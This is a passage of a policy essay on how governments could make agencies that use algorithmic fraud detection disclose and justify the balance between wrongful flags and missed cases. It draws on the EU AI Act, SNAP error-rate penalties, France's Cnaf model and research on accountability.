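*Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (Busuioc, 2020) uses a common definition of accountability, in which an organization gives information about its conduct, explains or justifies that conduct, and may face consequences. Most current rules on AI require some information and a little explanation. None of the four below requires an organization to state its error-cost ratio.

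| Rule | What it requires about errors | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Accuracy, overall and for particular groups | Duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 |
| EU Digital Services Act | Accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation | In force |
| US federal guidance on high-impact AI | Testing before deployment, with no set error measures | Agencies' deadline passed in April 2026 |
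| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | A scored questionnaire about a system's impact | In force since 2019 |

The AI Act comes closest to requiring organizations to state and justify their balance of errors. Under the European Commission's *Annex IV*, the provider of a high-risk system must document its key design choices, "what the system is designed to optimise for", and why its performance measures are appropriate. For a fraud detector, an honest answer would include the ratio between wrongful flags and missed cases. But a provider could also write that the system optimizes for accuracy, and the annex doesn't require it to report the two errors separately. The provider only has to explain trade-offs it made to comply with the act's technical requirements. The documentation goes to regulators, not to the public.

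Public bodies that use a high-risk system must also assess its effect on fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 27* lists what this assessment covers, including the groups likely to be affected and the specific harms they may suffer. So the assessment covers the harm of wrongful flags and the documentation covers performance, but neither has to weigh that harm against the harm of missed cases.

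These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for standalone systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. There is therefore no evidence yet of what the duties achieve. The amending regulation also lets smaller companies use a simplified form for the documentation, and lets public bodies reuse parts of their data protection assessments. The duties don't cover some of the systems described earlier, because the British agencies are outside the EU and the act's high-risk category for credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

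The Digital Services Act, which already applies, requires online platforms to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The largest platforms must break these figures down by language. The easiest errors for a platform to count are the removals it reversed on appeal. That count leaves out wrongful removals that users never appealed and illegal posts that the filter missed, so nobody can derive a ratio from it. The act's requirement that platforms give users a reason when they remove a post may do more to change the balance, because it makes wrongful removals more likely to be discovered. In the terms of the earlier model, this lowers the platform's blame ratio, even if nobody calculates it.

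The U.S. Office of Management and Budget issued guidance in April 2025 on "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Federal agencies must test such a system before deployment and complete an impact assessment that covers its purpose, expected benefits, data and possible effects on civil rights. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements, but the agency must publish a summary of its waivers. The guidance doesn't bind state agencies, such as those that run unemployment insurance in California and Michigan.

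Canada's federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results before a system goes into use. The questionnaire asks, among other things, how long a decision's effects last and whether they can be reversed, and it assigns the system to one of four levels. Higher levels bring stricter requirements, such as outside review and a human decision-maker. The level reflects how much a decision could hurt someone, but not how often the system will be wrong or in which direction. By spring 2024, departments had published fewer than 30 assessments, while researchers had counted about 300 automated tools in the federal government, though the requirement didn't apply to all of them.

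### Blame for the number itself

It is safer for officials not to publish a ratio of how bad one kind of error is compared with the other, because critics can quote it. If an official writes that one missed fraud is as bad as ten false accusations, claimants' advocates are likely to object, and if the official lowers the number to two, newspapers that campaign against fraud are likely to object instead.

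Amsterdam's experience would encourage that caution. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for welfare, ended Smart Check in November 2023. According to the Pulitzer Center, he later said it would have been hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias, and that other parties "would have rightly criticized me about that". The city went back to its caseworkers, although its own tests had found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Only the model risked failing a published standard, because the caseworkers did not have to meet one. The city promised a report on human bias but has postponed it several times.

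An organization can avoid this trap by publishing the same figures for the process that the system would replace. Amsterdam had those figures, which is rare, but they didn't lead the city to keep the model or correct its caseworkers' bias.

A legislature or citizens' panel could also approve the ratio, so that officials who follow it are less exposed to blame. Kentucky's judges released more defendants after the legislature recommended release, possibly because they expected to share the blame. But this approach resembles passing the buck. If the approved ratio turns out to be wrong, the officials who see its effects every day will have little reason to say so.

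### Errors that nobody can count

An organization can also object that it doesn't know its true error rates. Cofone and Strandburg reply that not knowing is itself a warning sign, and that policymakers might ban a system until someone produces an error profile. They add that anyone can observe how decisions are distributed across groups without knowing which decisions were right. A duty to disclose would give organizations a reason to collect the missing information.

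That reply is convincing for benefit agencies, which can measure most of their errors if they pay for it. Before its pilot, Amsterdam had experts reinvestigate the applications its model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. An agency can estimate how many cases it missed by checking a random sample of the claims its model passed. If the model passes 90,000 claims and the agency finds ten frauds in a sample of 1,000, it can report about 900 missed cases, with a plausible range of roughly 400 to 1,700. That estimate is imprecise, but good enough to distinguish a ratio of 2 from a ratio of 50. The reviewers' judgment is a weaker point, since Amsterdam admitted that its label of "investigation-worthy" was open to interpretation. Having two reviewers judge the same cases independently would show how much they disagree.

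The reply works less well for courts, which can't find out how many of the people they detained would have stayed out of trouble if released. But banning a risk assessment for that reason would leave the decisions to judges, whose wrongful detentions are just as hard to count.

### When the paperwork protects the organization

Disclosure can become the self-protection Michael Power described, in which an organization produces documents mainly to show that it followed a procedure. *Researchworthiness*, Smart Check's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, lists a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment, an AI impact assessment and an ethics guide, but omits the threshold and the error rates. In September 2025, almost two years after the city abandoned the model, the entry still contained the claim that the model judged applications better than staff and led to fewer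 unnecessary investigations. De Zwart told reporters that the city had used every tool in the responsible-AI kit and still continued with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea".

A short list of required numbers would leave an agency less room for reassuring prose. A rule could require the agency to state, on one page, its threshold, its intended ratio of wrongful flags to missed cases, the number of each it expects, and the method behind each figure. The agency could still choose a ratio to protect itself, but it would have to defend that ratio in terms of harm, and an auditor could check the forecast against the results a year later.

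Which decisions create paperwork also matters, because people have an incentive to choose the option that needs less writing. New York's police may have done this when they made fewer street stops, as may American banks when they reported more customers. Requiring caseworkers to justify every flag would probably lead to fewer flags, and requiring them to justify every pass would probably lead to more, regardless of how much harm each kind of error does. An agency that has to justify its threshold before deployment faces the same paperwork wherever it sets the threshold.

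## Rules that change who pays for a wrongful accusation

If missed cases cost an agency money and wrongful flags cost it nothing, the agency has an incentive to keep its threshold low, even if it publishes that threshold. Other remedies try to change these incentives directly by altering what overseers count, who pays for errors, who sets the error-cost ratio, or what happens to an official who follows that ratio.

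### Two error rates in American food assistance

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly called food stamps, helps about 36 million Americans buy groceries. The federal government has traditionally paid for the benefits, while the states decide who gets them. Reviewers check samples of each state's decisions every year and calculate two error rates.

The payment error rate is the amount a state overpaid or underpaid, as a share of all benefits. The national rate for fiscal 2025 was 10.62 percent, according to USDA (2026), the federal agriculture department. The anti-hunger group FRAC (2026) points out that this rate leaves out eligible families whom a state turned away or cut off. Those mistakes count toward the case and procedural error rate, which covers only refusals, terminations and suspensions. That rate was 43.81 percent in fiscal 2024, according to USDA's *Supplemental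 Nutrition Assistance Program*, a table of state results.

The 44 percent error rate can include families who were correctly refused. USDA's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* explains that a decision counts as an error if it was inaccurate or if the state followed the wrong procedure, such as by sending a confusing letter. Procedural faults may explain some very large swings in state rates, such as Utah's rise from 28 to 67 percent in a year and South Carolina's fall from 81 to 41.

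Under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the 2025 tax and spending law, states will start sharing the cost of benefits in October 2027, and how much a state pays will depend only on its payment error rate.

| Payment error rate | State's share of benefit costs |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% |
| 6% to just under 8% | 5% |
| 8% to just under 10% | 10% |
| 10% or more | 15% |

For the first year, a state can use its rate from either fiscal 2025 or fiscal 2026, according to Grocery Dive. Nine states have already qualified to pay nothing, Lieb (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates*.

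A state could save money without making any decision more accurate. In an invented example, a state pays $2 billion a year in benefits, with $208 million in errors, a rate of 10.4 percent, so it owes $300 million. Families with irregular earnings receive $200 million of the benefits and account for $40 million of the errors, because their incomes are hard to track. The state asks for so many documents that half the families in this group drop out. Benefits fall to $1.9 billion and errors to $188 million, or 9.9 percent, which reduces the state's bill to $190 million. The families who dropped out lose $100 million in benefits, most of which the state had been paying correctly.

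Older research suggests that states respond this way. Evelyn Brodkin and Michael Lipsky argued in 1983 that federal penalties for overpayment in cash welfare had led offices to demand more paperwork, which kept out eligible people who couldn't produce it. In 2003 Nader Kabbani and Parke Wilde studied food stamp offices that had begun making families reapply at least every three months. The practice lowered payment error rates but also lowered participation, especially among working families.

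States have also changed how they measure their food stamp errors. The Justice Department accused several of following a consultant's advice on how to make the errors look smaller, and Virginia and Wisconsin each paid about $7 million in 2017 to settle. When an organization helps produce the number that determines its penalty, that number needs an independent check.

A low payment error rate doesn't require wrongful refusals, however, and a well-run office can apparently keep both kinds of error low. Idaho and Utah both had payment error rates below 6 percent in fiscal 2024, but Idaho's case and procedural error rate was 18 percent and Utah's was 67. Nebraska DHHS's *Nebraska Reports Low SNAP Payment Error Rate for 2025* gives the state's payment error rate as 5.9 percent in fiscal 2025. USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2024) puts Nebraska's case and procedural error rate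 two years earlier at 13 percent, among the lowest in the country. Rachidi's *Why Congress Shouldn’t Change SNAP’s New Payment Error Approach* (2026) defends the new penalty on the grounds that low-income households are most affected by improper payments. She has a point, since an underpaid family has less to spend on food and an overpaid one may have to repay the money.

The penalty also has flaws unrelated to refusals. Since 2022, reviewers have counted a family's whole benefit as an overpayment after certain procedural errors, even if the family was eligible and got the right amount, according to *SNAP Includes Extensive Payment Accuracy System* by CBPP, a think tank that opposes the cost shift. The law also delays the cost shift by up to two years for the states with the highest error rates, according to CBPP's *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance*.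 The cut-off for a delay is about 13.3 percent, so a state at 13 percent would be better off for a while if it made more mistakes.

It is too early to know how the law has changed states' conduct. APHSA (2026), which represents state agencies, says Congress passed it near the end of fiscal 2025, so that year's figures mostly predate it. A useful test would compare states just above one of the cut-offs with states safely below 6 percent. If refusals and dropouts rise faster in the first group while need stays the same, the penalty is the likely cause.

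### AI tools for lowering the payment error rate

Several states have turned to AI for help. Michigan's tool reviews SNAP applications for possible errors before staff approve them. States Newsroom's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) reports that David Knezek, the health department's chief operating officer, described the tool to state senators while discussing how to meet the new federal requirements.

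Blake reported in Newsweek's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that the tool carried out 17,500 reviews in three months and found $150,000 in potential errors, or less than $9 per review. Nevada spent about $1 million on SAS software that gives possible errors a risk score. SAS says the software initially helped staff find $130,000 a month in overpayments, and the state says it hasn't caused any wrongful denials or delays. West Virginia has bought the same product for nearly $900,000. Florida's legislature set aside $4 million for a similar contract, a decision that Garcia traces to the federal cuts in *Florida may hire an AI vendor*.

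Michigan hasn't disclosed how often its tool flags cases with nothing wrong. The ACLU of Michigan, a civil liberties group, asked the state in August 2026 for evidence that the tool works, and warned that the state now has an incentive to deny benefits wrongly, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026). Staff still make every decision, but a caseworker who sees a flag can ask for more documents. If the family doesn't reply, the state can refuse the application without raising its payment error rate. Given the incentive, we would expect this to happen, but nobody has shown that it does.

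Congress could remove the incentive by adding the benefits that states wrongly refuse to the payment error rate. Reviewers already sample refusals, so they would only need to work out what each wrongly refused family should have received. From 2002, a federal law gave bonuses to states that did well on several measures, including wrongful refusals, but Congress ended the bonuses in 2018. Some states still set goals for both kinds of error. New Mexico asked its staff for a payment error rate of 6 percent or better and a case and procedural error rate of 1 percent in fiscal 2025, according to Kozlowski (2026), in *FFY 2025 SNAP Performance Report*. The case and procedural error rate had been 54 percent the year before, so the 1 percent goal was unlikely to guide anyone's work.

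Even a combined rate would not count the families in the invented example who gave up before the state refused them, so overseers would also have to track participation.

### Predicting underpayments in France

What a model predicts also determines which errors an agency finds. France's family benefits agency, Cnaf, oversees payments to 13.8 million households a month. Since January 2026, it has used a new model to choose which households to check. Cnaf's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) explains that the model predicts whether a household has been overpaid by at least €600 over at least six months; it doesn't predict underpayments.

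The agency built the model carefully in other respects. It trained the model on 12,000 households that it had picked at random and checked, so the data aren't limited to people someone already suspected. Eighteen percent of the households had the kind of overpayment the model looks for. The agency left nationality, sex and address out of the model and published the weight of every variable.

Cnaf's ethics committee, which includes academics, anti-poverty groups and the agency's own managers, twice questioned what the model was built to target. In June 2025 members asked why it ignored underpayments. The agency's director, Nicolas Grivel, replied that it was preparing a separate model to help people claim the in-work benefit, according to Cnaf's minutes, *Séance du comité d’éthique sur les usages des données* (2025). In October a member objected that errors occur in both directions. The agency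 answered that claimants or staff eventually correct 90 percent of underpayments but only 40 percent of overpayments, according to the minutes of that meeting. The agency had already considered other targets while building the model and had kept the one from the previous version.

The argument from correction rates is reasonable, and it is based on results instead of reputation. If the two errors started out equally large, six times as much overpayment as underpayment would remain after two years. Looking for overpayments first would then be right unless a euro missing from a poor family's budget does more than six times the harm of a euro paid out by mistake. The agency says overpayments are also more common initially, which would raise that figure. But the correction rates don't include the harm done while an underpaid family waits. The agency also doesn't have to choose, since a model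 could predict any large, lasting error in either direction.

Cnaf's model selects an underpaid family for a check only if that family resembles an overpaid one. In a press pack issued in April 2026, Cnaf nevertheless describes the model as a way to identify underpayments too. Checks do find underpayments, which make up a quarter of the money corrected.

The agency has also kept the €600 target it chose in 2018. Benefits have risen with inflation since then, so that figure now covers smaller errors in real terms. The agency acknowledges that the new model may therefore target more people.

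A model that checks existing claims is less able to reach people who never apply. France's Court of Auditors reports, in a study on the Sénat's website, that just under 30 percent of people entitled to the in-work benefit weren't claiming it in 2017. A separate model could find some of them, and the agency already uses its data in campaigns to reach people who don't claim. But this kind of model also wrongly flags some people. According to a document from the Assemblée nationale, the government's modernization office warned that people who apply after being invited and are then refused may be discouraged from claiming anything later. Having two models also lets an agency avoid deciding how much staff time each kind of error deserves. The French agency predicts unclaimed benefits but hasn't put them on the same scale as overpayments.

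### A price for each wrongful flag

A legislature could make an agency pay a fixed sum from its own budget to everyone it wrongly flags, without requiring them to apply. If the agency compares only its own costs, these payments would lower its error-cost ratio and so raise its threshold for flagging people.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a missed fraud costs the agency £700, a wrongful flag costs it £20 in staff time, and the person flagged suffers £200 of harm that the agency ignores.

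| Compensation per wrongful flag | Cost to the agency | Error-cost ratio | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £20 | 35 | 3% |
| £50 | £70 | 10 | 9% |
| £200 | £220 | 3.2 | 24% |

If the agency pays £200 to each person it wrongly flags, an amount equal to the harm, it sets its threshold at 24 percent, which would be best for everyone. If only a quarter of those people receive the payment, the agency expects to pay £50 per wrongful flag and sets its threshold at 9 percent. Compensation could also offset fear of blame. If an agency feared scandal so much that it treated a missed fraud as a £1,400 loss, it would need to pay £420 per wrongful flag to return to 24 percent.

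Making an agency compensate people it wrongly accuses can change its procedures as well as its threshold for accusing someone. A month's notice before Britain's child benefit suspensions would have cost about £1.5 million, and about 14,400 eligible families lost payments without it. If the tax authority had owed each family more than about £104 in compensation, giving notice would have been cheaper.

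The Netherlands has tried something similar for late decisions. Under a law in force since 2009, a person who is still waiting after the deadline can send the agency a formal reminder. If the agency doesn't decide within two weeks, it owes a daily penalty, originally €20 rising to €40, up to a maximum of €1,260. Some people began filing information requests mainly to collect the money, and parliament removed information requests from the scheme in 2016. The immigration service later fell so far behind on asylum cases that penalties mounted, and the government suspended them for those cases in 2020. A state that penalizes itself for mistakes can also cancel the penalties, and it is most likely to do so when mistakes are most common.

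The charge must also leave the people who choose the threshold worse off. The legal scholar Joanna Schwartz studied how 100 American jurisdictions paid for lawsuits against the police. Some police departments paid from their own budgets, but that didn't always leave them worse off, because the local government could give them more money to cover the payments.

Compensation also gives an agency a new reason to deny that a flag was wrong. The agency could make it harder for people to clear themselves, or treat everyone who doesn't reply as guilty. Someone outside the agency would therefore have to decide which flags were wrong and check a sample of the people who never replied.

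### Who sets the ratio

Prices and penalties work only if somebody is responsible for responding to them. In the British child benefit case, staff at a workshop dropped a safeguard that had been part of the pilot, and no senior official had to approve the change. A rule could require one named official to approve the threshold and the intended ratio in writing, and to do so again if anyone changes the data, the checks or the consequences of a flag.

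British banks have worked under a similar rule since 2016, with a named senior manager answerable for each main area of the business. In a 2020 review, about 95 percent of the firms that responded told the regulator that the rule had improved individuals' behavior. Firms have a reason to say that to a regulator, so this is weak evidence. A person named as responsible may also become more defensive, because they will be blamed for a notorious missed case.

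The owner's other targets therefore matter, because an official judged on savings will tend to choose a ratio that produces them. A separate team whose budget doesn't depend on how much fraud the agency finds could set the ratio and measure the errors.

The best evidence for this kind of separation comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in which some auditors were randomly assigned to factories, received fixed pay from a central fund, and had a sample of their work rechecked. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't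 show that separation alone would have been enough. The auditors also only measured compliance with the standard and had no role in setting it.

France's ethics committee, an outside body, can ask the agency for explanations and statistics, and it has received both, but the agency makes the decisions. Critics who want more than this, including the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2026), are challenging the algorithm in court.

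A weakness of renewed approval is that someone must decide which changes are big enough to need it. American medical device manufacturers need a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, but they first judge for themselves whether a change meets that standard. A benefits agency in that position might call the removal of a payroll check a minor adjustment. A fixed expiry date would help by forcing a review even if nobody reported a change. It would also have caught the slow erosion of the French €600 limit.

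### Protecting officials who follow the ratio

An official who follows a reasonable ratio will still miss some frauds, and one of them may be reported in the newspapers. Legal cover would spare that official discipline or a lawsuit if they had followed a ratio approved in public beforehand. Kentucky judges' response to the new bail law suggests that such backing can matter.

The comparison is cleaner in medicine. Active-duty American service members generally can't sue over treatment at a military hospital, though their families can. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber (2019) estimated that this immunity reduced the intensity of hospital care by about 5 percent, with no measurable harm to patients. Fear of lawsuits had apparently led doctors to provide care that didn't help. But when three states made it much harder to sue emergency doctors, Daniel Waxman and colleagues (2014) found little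 change in how many scans the doctors ordered or how many patients they admitted. These doctors may not have trusted the new protection, or they may have been ordering scans out of habit or because they wanted to be sure.

Legal cover does not protect an official from a minister's anger or a hostile headline. It could also protect a careless official who keeps applying an approved ratio after learning that wrongful flags do far more damage than expected. The cover should lapse if the official conceals results or ignores a scheduled review.

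Officials also need a safe way to report mistakes. American pilots and air traffic controllers can send confidential reports to a system that NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Denmark introduced a similar guarantee in 2001, and reports from its air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to 980 in the first year. Incidents can't have increased that much in a year, so most must previously have gone unreported.

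A benefits agency could use such a system to learn about wrongful flags that its statistics miss, such as those from a rule that keeps flagging people who live near a border. The reports couldn't replace a random sample, because they include only what staff noticed and chose to mention. Pilots also have a stronger reason to report problems than caseworkers do, because a pilot may die from an ignored hazard, while a caseworker loses nothing by ignoring a wrongful flag.

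### Whether accountability makes people more defensive

All of these rules except the protections for officials add accountability, which may lead people who fear blame to protect themselves more. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, 1999), a review of several decades of mostly laboratory experiments, found that accountability has no single effect. People who know what their audience wants tend to move toward it, while people who learn only after making a decision that they must explain it tend to stick to it and defend it.

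Accountability makes people think more carefully and self-critically only under narrow conditions. Before forming an opinion, they have to know that they will answer to someone whose views are unknown to them. That person should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care more about accuracy and how the decision was reached than about a particular result.

An official who reports to a minister known to hate benefit fraud is in almost the opposite position, as is one who doesn't have to explain a threshold until after a scandal. By these findings, an official should defend the ratio before deployment, to reviewers who include people worried about each kind of error, so that no one view would obviously please them all.

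Later studies suggest that judging people by their process is not always better than judging them by outcomes. Bart de Langhe, Stijn van Osselaer and Berend Wierenga (2011) found that when a task could be broken into separate cues, people accountable for their process made better judgments than people accountable for outcomes. The advantage disappeared when the judgment depended entirely on how the cues combined.

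Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to different kinds of accountability. People held accountable for their accuracy made better forecasts than those held accountable for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. The reasoning group shared knowledge more usefully, and holding people accountable for both gave some of each benefit.

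Judging people by outcomes may have worked in the tournament because of how it was scored. Every question eventually had a known answer, and forecasters lost points for being too confident in either direction. A benefits agency judged on outcomes is usually scored on the fraud it missed but not on the honest people it flagged. An agency that can count both errors could reasonably judge its officials by outcomes. A court can't count its wrongful detentions, so it would do better to judge its officials by how they chose the threshold.
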